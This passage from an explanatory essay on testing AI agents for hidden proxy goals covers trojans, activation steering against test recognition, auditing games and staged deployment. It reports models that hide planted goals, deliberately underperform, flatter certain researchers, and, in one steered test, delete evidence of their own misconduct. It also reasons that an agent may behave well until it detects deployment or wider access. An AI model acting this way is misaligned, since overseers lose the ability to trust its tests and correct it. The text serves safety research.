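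The calculation can also overstate how much the tests show, because it treats them as independent. If the people who designed the ten tests have the same blind spots, all ten might catch the same half of the separable proxies and miss the other half. Ten passes would then give the same probabilities as a single pass in the table, with 0.111 on a separable proxy.

An agent with an inseparable proxy does damage only if it meets a situation where the goals diverge and can act competently there. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, the risk after ten passes is $0.125\times0.5\times0.5$, or about 3%. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends films, but it would be a very high risk for an agent that could do irreversible harm on a large scale.

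### Three hundred runs without a failure

Testers can also avoid hypotheses about goals and simply estimate how often the agent fails. If it fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, it gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac3n.$$

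By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, testers who see no failures in 300 runs can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs.

The limit applies only to the distribution the runs came from. An agent that reaches the coin in each of 300 random levels where the coin is always against the right-hand wall probably fails in fewer than 1% of such levels. The rule gives no limit for levels where the coin is elsewhere. When Armstrong and colleagues placed the coin at random, their agent missed it in about 41% of levels.

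If deployment mixes familiar and unfamiliar situations, the upper limit on the failure rate rises with the share of unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 95% of real cases come from the tested distribution and 5% do not. The agent might fail in 1% of the familiar cases and in every unfamiliar one, for an overall rate of nearly 6%. More clean test runs can push the limit for familiar cases toward zero, but the overall limit never drops below 5%.

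### Predicting an agent that knows its environment

The rule of three uses only whether the agent failed. Testers might learn more if they could assume that the agent is rational and well informed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much more.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and picked the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision in the training environment. Testers observe the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the resulting utility (on a scale from 0 to 1), and see every available decision often enough to learn its effects. In this basic version, the testers know what the agent wants but not what it believes would happen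 if part of the environment changed.

Suppose someone intervenes to fix a set of variables $Z$ at the values $z$. The agent's *preference gap* between two decisions, $d$ and $d^*$, is the extra utility it expects from $d$ in the changed environment. If the gap is positive under every causal model that fits the observations, the testers can rule out $d^*$. An agent is *weakly predictable* if they can rule out at least one decision in this way. Theorem 1 establishes that in circumstances $c$ they can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

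$$\frac{m_d\,r_d}{r_d+u_d}\;>\;\frac{m_{d^*}\,r_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{r_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

Here $P_d$ gives the probabilities observed when the agent chooses $d$. In a share $r_d=P_d(c,z)$ of cases, the circumstances were $c$ and the variables had the values $z$ anyway, so the testers have seen what happens, and $m_d$ is the average utility in those cases. In a share $u_d=1-P_d(z)$, the variables had other values, so nobody has seen what would happen with the values $z$. The left-hand fraction is calculated with the worst possible outcomes in the unseen cases for $d$, and the right-hand fraction with the best possible outcomes in those for $d^*$. If the inequality still holds, the agent cannot prefer $d^*$. If it fails for every alternative $d$, some model that fits all the observations makes $d^*$ at least as good as every alternative.

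In the paper's main example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It learned their effects in a population where 40% of patients had blood pressure at a certain level. Among those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. A hospital now wants to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at that level.

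In the worst case for treatment 1, it works only for the 40% who had that blood pressure anyway. In the best case for treatment 0, it works for half of that 40% and all of the other 60%, which makes 80%. Treatment 1's advantage could therefore be as low as $0.4-0.8=-0.4$. With the assumptions reversed, treatment 0 works for 20% and treatment 1 for everyone, so treatment 0's advantage could be as low as $0.2-1=-0.8$. Because both figures are negative, the testers cannot rule out either treatment.

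The observations have still narrowed the possible gap in favour of treatment 1, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Watching more patients from the same population won't narrow it further, because this range remains even when the testers know every observed probability exactly.

A population more like the future patients would help. If a share $s$ of patients had the relevant blood pressure, and the treatments worked as often among them as before, the worst-case gap in favour of treatment 1 would be $1.5s-1$. If $s$ exceeded two thirds, this gap would be positive and the testers could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1.

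### More environments, and changes nobody can specify

Testing in several environments can achieve something similar. Theorem 2 covers an agent grounded in environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the variables that will change. For each decision, testers can use whichever environment gives the most informative limit.

Suppose future patients will have a fixed blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of current patients happen to have both. With the success rates above, the worst-case gap in favour of treatment 1 is −0.55. The testers run a trial that fixes the diet, and 80% of the patients in it have the right blood pressure. If the same success rates hold among those 80%, the worst-case gap is 0.2, so the testers can rule out treatment 0 without running a trial that fixes both.

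This result is encouraging for probing, but it requires the testers to know which variables will change and what values they will take. Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns only that some variables will change, in a way the testers cannot specify. The testers then cannot rule out any decision in any circumstances, whatever the agent has done before. The worst-case gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, the same as with no observations.

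Partial knowledge of the change can restore some predictability. In another version of the medical example, the hospital wants to use the system for older patients. The testers know that 90% of these patients have the blood pressure that 40% of the earlier patients had, but not what else differs about them. The worst-case gaps for patients with that blood pressure are then about −0.55 and −1. Bellot and colleagues note that this calculation can be too pessimistic, because the limit it uses is not always the tightest possible.

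Predictions get worse if the agent has a proxy. Suppose the medical system has formed its own notion of health, $Y^*$, and pursues that instead of the biomarker $Y$ that the designers measure. The designers assume that whenever the biomarker indicates health, the system's own notion agrees with probability at least $\alpha$. The worst-case gap in favour of treatment 1 is now

$$\alpha\,P_1(Z=z,\,Y=1)-1=0.4\,\alpha-1,$$

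and the corresponding figure for treatment 0 is $0.2\,\alpha-1$. With $\alpha=0.9$, they come to −0.64 and −0.82. With $\alpha=0$, both are −1, and the system's behaviour reveals nothing about its choice.

Even $\alpha=1$ gives only −0.6 for treatment 1, compared with −0.4 when the designers know the goal. A high $\alpha$ also doesn't rule out that the system counts some patients as healthy when the biomarker does not. The designers can't measure $\alpha$ by watching the system, because $Y^*$ is hidden from them.

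Friedl and colleagues describe the method as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the intended goal when the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues claim that it works without any knowledge of how the proxy and the goal are related in the new environment, because the limits already allow for every possibility. On either reading, designers must assume something about how the proxy relates to the intended goal.

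All these limits are worst cases, because they treat a far-fetched causal model as no less possible than a sensible one if both fit the observations. To conclude more than this, testers have to decide which beliefs and goals are more plausible before seeing the test results, which again requires starting probabilities such as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

### Models with equal scores

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that a training procedure can be *underspecified*, meaning that it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution but differ in other ways.

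Researchers already knew that models can rely on misleading features. One network that diagnosed skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improved its predictions on the original images, so training any model to predict well on those images would have favored using the ink. If all failures were of this kind, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way.

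D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's initial state and the order of its training examples. Models with equivalent scores on ordinary test data often gave different results on *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on.

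Designers could use the same method to estimate how much an agent's goal depends on chance in training. They might train twenty copies with different seeds and look for separable proxies in each. If the copies have several different goals, training evidently does little to favor the intended one, and a low starting probability for an inseparable proxy would be hard to defend. If all twenty have the same goal, chance matters less, but the goal may still be wrong, as with the CoinRun agents, which generally shared the habit of running right.

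*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied which of two grammar rules language models learn when their training examples fit both. A model can turn "My dog can swim" into "Can my dog swim?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can swim will bark", only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Which rule the models favoured depended on characteristics of the training data. Designers can therefore use the data to influence which rule a model learns, even if chance also plays a part.

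### Predicting goals from training history

Designers of agents need to predict an agent's goal from a record of its training, and the maze experiments by Brown and Young come closer to allowing this. They found that shape generally influenced an agent's later choices more than colour did. Agents that had learned to seek one object and then a second also kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even when the second object lacked them.

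*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* turns these patterns into a simple model. An agent's preference for an object is a sum of learned values for its features, and some features gain value faster than others. Write $\phi$ for the features of the training goal, $\phi'$ for those of another object and $S$ for a table of how readily the network learns about each feature. If the agent starts with no preferences and trains to convergence, then

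$$\frac{\text{value of the other object}}{\text{value of the training goal}}=\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that shape has a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, and that features do not affect one another. An agent that trained on a red cross would value a black cross $4/5$ as much as a red cross, and a red ring $1/5$ as much. The full model had 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When the researchers fitted it only to agents that had trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents that had trained on two.

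With a model like this, designers could adjust the starting probability they assign to a proxy without building the environment that would reveal it. That would change the 7 to 1 odds, which further passed tests cannot do. But Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. They also checked the predictions against the agents' choices, which nobody could do for an inseparable proxy before deployment.

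The patterns may not hold even in similar tasks. In Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line experiment, colour mattered more than shape. A forecast based on the newer mazes would probably have been wrong about this.

### Is the intended goal the simple one?

The tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions is a more general source of starting probabilities. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents evidence that this tendency is strong, and that even a modest reduction in it can make networks generalize much worse. The tendency makes goals like the lawnmower's less likely, because they need an extra clause about what the designers can build. It may also make it less likely that an agent will behave well only until it sees some subtle sign of deployment. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input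 changes little, whereas such an agent has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a slight cue.

Other proxies need no extra clause because they stay the same in tests and in deployment. Examples are a reporter's goal of always saying what its designers would find convincing and an agent's goal of getting a high number at its reward input. A preference for simplicity could favor such proxies over the intended goal, which may be more complicated.

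Some people use simplicity to argue that schemers are likely. A schemer could have almost any goal, including a very simple one, and still behave well in training to protect it. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is too ambiguous to support this argument. If it means "has a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes", then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely.

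Goodman's puzzle raises the same difficulty, because whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the language. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green otherwise) would have to mention the date to define "green". For a neural network, the nearest thing to a language is its architecture, its training algorithm and what it has already learned. A goal that takes one short sentence in English may therefore be hard for it to learn.

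A preference for simple functions does not always help either. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks where the usual preference is too strong, and concludes that simplicity is a good guide on average but not for every task. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that researchers who can show that training favours simple models must still explain why that leads to good generalization.

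Designers who rely on simplicity therefore need evidence about their particular goal and network. "Get the coin" and "move right" are about equally short in English, but the CoinRun agents learned to move right.

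## Safeguards that do not need a separating environment

Designers need evidence other than behaviour in tests to change the odds between the intended goal and an inseparable proxy (7 to 1 in the worked example). They can look for it inside the network, where a proxy may leave traces even if it never affects a test result. They can also accept that they don't know the agent's goal and limit the damage it can do when the proxy and the intended goal diverge.

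### Describing a situation instead of building it

The usual way to remove rare bad behaviour is *adversarial training*. An adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the designers train the model to behave well on those inputs. This fails against the agent that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048, because the adversary would have to factor the number to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour.

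Paul Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by requiring it only to describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave badly in that situation, and training penalizes the model if it would. This method is called *relaxed adversarial training*, and the description is called a *pseudo-input*. The fullest account is Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

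The overseer only checks that behaviour is *acceptable*, which is a lower standard than good performance. A model can make honest mistakes or do nothing interesting and still meet it. For example, a lawnmower could miss a strip of grass and pass, but it would fail if it deliberately flattened the flower beds. Christiano wants a standard that doesn't make a hard task much harder, but is strict enough that designers would be happy with any model that always meets it and earns a high average reward.

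He sets two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if a model would behave unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input easily. The first condition excludes descriptions that build in the bad behaviour, such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", since no model could behave acceptably on those.

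Hubinger would rather allow any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. If $\alpha$ is a description, the probability of unacceptable behaviour on a deployment input is roughly

$$\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha).$$

If one input in a million will contain the factors, and the agent misbehaves on nearly all of those, the product is about one in a million. The description about killing everyone no longer causes a problem, because its probability is close to zero for a good model. The formula can underestimate the risk because it uses only the worst description. It is exact when that description covers all the bad inputs and no others.

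The second factor is the hard part. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write down, so the overseer has to understand the model well enough to see that the model checks for the factors and what it does when it finds them. Hubinger's overseer is a human who can consult the model itself, but a model with a bad goal might give bad advice. The overseer could instead consult an older version that the designers trust, and check each new version before it has changed enough to deceive the old one.

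Hubinger concludes that the scheme has little chance of working unless designers can make models transparent. The overseer can reject a model when unsure, but must be highly certain to approve one, so a harmless model that nobody understands would be rejected. He considers the most critical condition to be the existence of a model that is both competitive and transparent enough to approve. The overseer also has to consider how the model would change with more time to think, because a model that is honest today might later conclude that deception is to its advantage.

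Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a later attempt at one part of the problem. The goal is to calculate how often a model would trigger a catastrophe detector without finding any input that does. Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is

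$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40},$$

which no amount of sampling could measure. The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same inputs activated all 20 features, the probability would be one in 100.

Such estimates could reveal an agent that behaves well only because it recognizes tests. Even an agent that is extremely good at this will probably mistake a test for deployment now and then. Its chance of attempting a catastrophe in a test may be so small that testers never see an attempt, but it is still much larger than a harmless agent's. This approach is still unproven. In its experiments, the Alignment Research Center had not beaten importance sampling, a standard method that samples rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Its researchers also did not know how to build a catastrophe detector with the properties they need.

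### Training against disturbed activations

*Latent adversarial training* also avoids the need to find a bad input, and researchers have tried it on real networks. The adversary leaves the input alone and disturbs the network's activations partway through the calculation. Split the network into a first part $f$, which turns an input into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an output. Training then solves

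$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each training input $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the adversary picks the disturbance $\delta_i$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that makes the error $\mathcal L$ largest. The designers then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to keep this error small. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary adds $\delta_i$ to $x_i$ itself.

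A disturbance might put the network in roughly the state that a secret trigger would cause, even if nobody knows the trigger. It might also put the network in states that no real input can produce, which would waste some of the training.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this on *trojans*, which are responses that somebody has trained a network to give to a specific trigger. They planted eight trojans in an image classifier, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature that already occurred in some images. They then trained the network further on clean images, without trying to show it the triggers, and compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random disturbances.

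Defences of this sort often reduce accuracy on normal images, so Casper and colleagues compared the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. Latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the patch trojans and for 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training. For trojans with natural triggers, the advantage was only 1.5%. This result is less encouraging for proxy goals, because the cues an agent picks up by itself are more likely to be ordinary features of the world than patches pasted onto an image.

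The results for text were mixed. In a classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, latent adversarial training removed the same trojans better with one set of training data and worse with another. With some settings, all three methods, including random disturbances, made a trojan more entrenched.

Casper and colleagues found this because they had planted the trojans and could check them afterwards. Designers worried about an unknown trigger would not know whether training had removed it or strengthened it. The method is also sensitive to which layer the adversary disturbs. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing results, including those on robustness, but designers with an unknown problem would have to choose without that information.

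They suggest a variant in which the adversary tries to make the model produce a particular harmful output. Designers would then need to know which output they fear, such as a payment to an unapproved account, but not what would cause it.

### Steering a model to treat a test as real

If an agent behaves well only because it recognizes a test, designers can try to interfere with the recognition. In *activation steering*, they add a direction $v$ to the network's activations $h$ while it runs:

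$$\tilde h=h+\lambda v.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. A direction for "this is a test" can come from paired prompts like those Heidari and colleagues used.

Hua and colleagues tried this on a model whose behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to write type hints (notes in Python code that state a variable's data type) in tests but not in deployment, and to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that steering the model toward deployment reduced its use of type hints.

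Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a similar experiment on a commercial model whose hidden behaviour, if any, was unknown. The researchers suppressed directions connected with test recognition and counted misaligned actions in three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
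| Invented temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the first set of scenarios, the researchers also steered along ten random directions at the same strength. The model mentioned tests a little less often and never took a misaligned action, so the increase wasn't simply the effect of disturbing the network. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes made it do worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on the temptations.

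In one test scenario, the model learned that a scan was about to expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence unnoticed during a maintenance period. It normally refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a test-related direction, it deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused partly because it silently recognized the test. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic thinks steering may simply have made it reason worse.

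A drop in good behaviour also does not show that the model has a hidden goal. Anthropic points out that recognizing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. When its researchers repeated the experiment with longer conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not start harmful projects of its own, as an agent with a proxy goal might well have done.

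A direction's name can also mislead. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to scheming and found that this increased its evaluation awareness. Features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, had a similar effect. A researcher who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was involved.

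Too much steering also breaks a model. Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from one of their models at some steering strengths and layers. Designers therefore have to steer hard enough to stop the model from recognizing the test but not so hard that it stops working, and they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. A model that still behaves well may have the intended goal, or it may still recognize the test in a way that the chosen steering direction didn't capture.

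The experiment is likely to remain relevant. According to Anthropic, the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Blind audits of models with planted goals

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other people try to find out what it is. In a game run by Marks and colleagues (2025), the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the reward, and the model was trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another game, some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and auditors who could only talk to the models and see their outputs could not identify which ones did so.

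People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

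With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for one technique, such as forcing the model's reply to begin with certain words or making it write the user's next message. One tool that did use the internals, steering the model toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to misconduct they had not learned.

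Internal tools did help with some models. One model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool breaks activations down into features that people can often label. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy.

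Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never thinks of mentioning an employer will miss this, just as testers of Pong agents missed the opponent's paddle. No internal tool helped, but when the auditing agent made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent the missing factor, and it then checked how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

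The last step in that audit was still an ordinary behavioural test. If the proxy were inseparable, the agent could suspect it but could not confirm the suspicion with such a test.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type best resembles a future model whose bad goal arises by accident. They also warn that narrow additional training may leave clearer traces than ordinary training would.

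### Readings need known answers too

To show that they can read a goal from a model's activations correctly, researchers need models whose goals are known. If they can learn a model's goal only from its behaviour, they can check their readings only on proxies that tests can expose. They would again be extrapolating if they assumed the same readings work on a proxy that no test can tell apart from the intended goal.

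Planting goals is a partial solution. Designers could multiply two large primes, train a model to misbehave when it sees the factors, and give auditors only the product. Without the factors, the auditors could not build a separating environment, but the designers would know which goal they had planted. If auditors regularly detected such models by examining their internals, that would be direct evidence that internal methods can find proxies that auditors cannot separate from the intended goal by testing.

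A planted goal may still differ from one that arises in normal training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models from a public collection, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The training that planted the rules had also damaged the models, lowering their scores on a conversation test to 85.7% of the original model's score. Planting the same rules again with a gentler method restored much of the lost ability.

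They then applied nine tools to both sets. One of them, the *logit lens*, translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce if the calculation ended there. It improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, it also tended to work better on models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). How well a tool appears to work can therefore depend on side effects of how the test model was made, even when the hidden rule stays the same.

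A model may recognize one prompt as a test and not the next, which further complicates reading test recognition from its activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses this with a model that learned to add a marker to its output when it takes a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Researchers can then check the activation reading for each prompt against whether the marker appears. But a model trained to mark its recognition may represent it more clearly than a model without that training.

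How far a clean audit should shift the odds depends on these checks. Suppose an audit raises a false alarm on 5% of models that have the intended goal, and detects an inseparable proxy as often as the agent in AuditBench detected planted behaviours. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate was 22.2%, while the best tool on the easiest type reached 86.6%. After a clean audit, the odds of 7 to 1 become

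$$7\times\frac{0.95}{1-0.222}\approx 8.5\qquad\text{or}\qquad 7\times\frac{0.95}{1-0.866}\approx 50$$

to 1. The first is hardly an improvement, and the second would be a great one. The 5% is invented. AuditBench could not supply a real figure, because every model in it had something to find.

### Agents that ask for help

Designers who can't determine an agent's goal can still have someone other than the agent decide in situations where the goal matters. Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Such an agent needs a measure of unfamiliarity and a threshold above which it hands control to a supervisor.

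Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, and pursuing a proxy instead of the intended goal would change ten of them. An alarm that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives the supervisor about 109 payments to check each day and lets one bad payment through. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99% and wrongly flag 10%. A bad payment would then get through about once every ten days, but the supervisor would have about 1,000 payments to check each day.

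This calculation assumes that the alarm responds to cases where the goals diverge. But the alarm measures unfamiliarity, which does not always coincide with divergence. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, every object is familiar and only the arrangement is new. The critic's estimates of future reward hardly depended on the coin, so an alarm based on them would probably stay silent while the agent ran past the coin. An alarm that compared whole images with the training images might detect the new arrangement, but it might also go off at every new background.

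An agent that deliberately pursues a proxy has no reason to ask for help, so the alarm has to be outside its control. The supervisor also has to know the right answer. In the guarded diamond case, a supervisor who sees a diamond on the screen will tell the system to carry on, whether or not the diamond is still there.

### Several models that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) take a different approach to unfamiliar cases. They train several models that all fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, and then choose between them. A simple version with two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, would minimize

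$$\text{error}(f_1)+\text{error}(f_2)+\lambda\,P\big(f_1(u)=f_2(u)\big).$$

The errors are on labelled training examples, $u$ is a new example without a label, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages agreement. For CoinRun, the new examples could be images of levels with the coin in odd places. One model might learn to head for the coin, and the other might learn to head right. To pick one, the designers need to score only a few cases where the two disagree. With eight candidates, three well-chosen cases could be enough, because each can rule out half of those left.

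The designers need a collection of new examples in which the relevant factor varies, but they don't have to know in advance which factor that is. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every new image too, those images give no basis for the models to split over its position. The models may also split over something irrelevant, such as background colour, in which case neither may have the intended goal.

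Designers can also keep all the models and let the system act only when they agree. Hubinger notes that one acceptable model is then enough to keep the outputs acceptable, provided the models differ enough for their failures to be nearly independent. If each of five models independently has a 30% chance of a wrong goal, all five are wrong with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If training tends to give them all the same wrong goal, as it did with the CoinRun agents, that probability is still 30%. Training the models to disagree is one way to make them different enough.

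### Widening access in steps

Designers can also use deployment as the separating environment, if they limit it enough that any failure is survivable. They give the agent to a few users or let it make only small payments, watch what it does, and widen its access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic noticed the most concerning behaviours of Claude Mythos Preview this way, during monitored use after its 24-hour review.

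Hubinger analyses a simple model that shows how large the steps can be. Suppose the agent has behaved acceptably in $N$ runs and the next step adds $M$ more. Assume that all the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and that before the first run every failure rate was equally likely. (This is a pessimistic starting point.) Then

$$P(\text{at least one failure in the next }M\text{ runs})=\frac{M}{N+M+1}.$$

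A step that doubles the total number of runs has about a 50% chance of producing a failure, and a step that adds a tenth has about a 9% chance. If the designers can recover from one failure but not from two, the risk of disaster falls to about 25% for the doubling and 0.8% for the smaller step.

Widening access in small steps means fewer failures happen before the designers notice the first one and stop. This helps little if the first failure is irreversible, or if its effects appear only after the next step. Small steps also don't make a failure less likely in the long run. Under these assumptions, the chance of no failure between 1,000 runs and a million is about one in 1,000, whether access widens in one jump or in a hundred steps.

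Like the rule of three, the formula applies only to more runs of the same kind, such as more users with similar requests. After a year of faultless small payments, designers should still treat the first large payment as an untested case. *Safety Cases* (2024) borrows a practice from other industries in which developers write a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, so a new setting would need a new argument.

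An agent that plans ahead may also wait for wider access before misbehaving. By the earlier formula, the more it could gain by misbehaving, the less sure it needs to be that it is not in a test. If wider access makes the possible gain as large as the loss from detection, it needs to be only 50% sure. Good behaviour at the early steps is then weak evidence of good behaviour at the later ones, where misbehaviour would also do more harm.

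### Which obstacles each safeguard addresses

The safeguards differ in which of the four sources of inseparability they can help with, even when they work as intended.

| Safeguard | Properties nobody can check | Missing affordances or skills | Factors nobody thought of | Recognition of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed adversarial training | No, the overseer must judge the outcome | Affordances, if someone can describe them | Only if the adversary thinks of them | Yes, including cues that nobody can produce |
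| Latent adversarial training | No, it needs correct answers | No | Yes, if a disturbance imitates them | Possibly, if a disturbance imitates the cue |
| Activation steering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Audits of the model's internals | Possibly | No, for skills the model lacks | Yes | Yes |
| Asking for help | No, the supervisor must know the answer | Affordances, if they look unfamiliar | Yes, if they look unfamiliar | Only if the alarm is outside the agent's control |
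| Models that disagree | No, someone must choose between them | Affordances, if they appear in the new examples | Yes, if they vary in the new examples | Only if the new examples contain the cue |
| Stepwise access | No | Affordances, one step at a time | Yes, if they occur at an early step | Partly, since an agent may wait |

The first column is nearly empty because most of these methods need someone who can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Audits are a possible exception. An auditor might find that the reporter in the vault works out what a human would believe and never uses the diamond's location, and could reject it without knowing whether the diamond is there. The auditor would first have to show that the method can distinguish such a reporter from an honest one, which would require training an example of each. Designers can't label the cases where the two differ, so they would have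 trouble knowing whether the "honest" example was really honest.

Like behavioural tests, audits cover only the current model, so designers have to repeat them after each round of training. Designers also have to repeat audits when a customer gets a larger computing budget, if the longer reasoning it allows could change what the model does.
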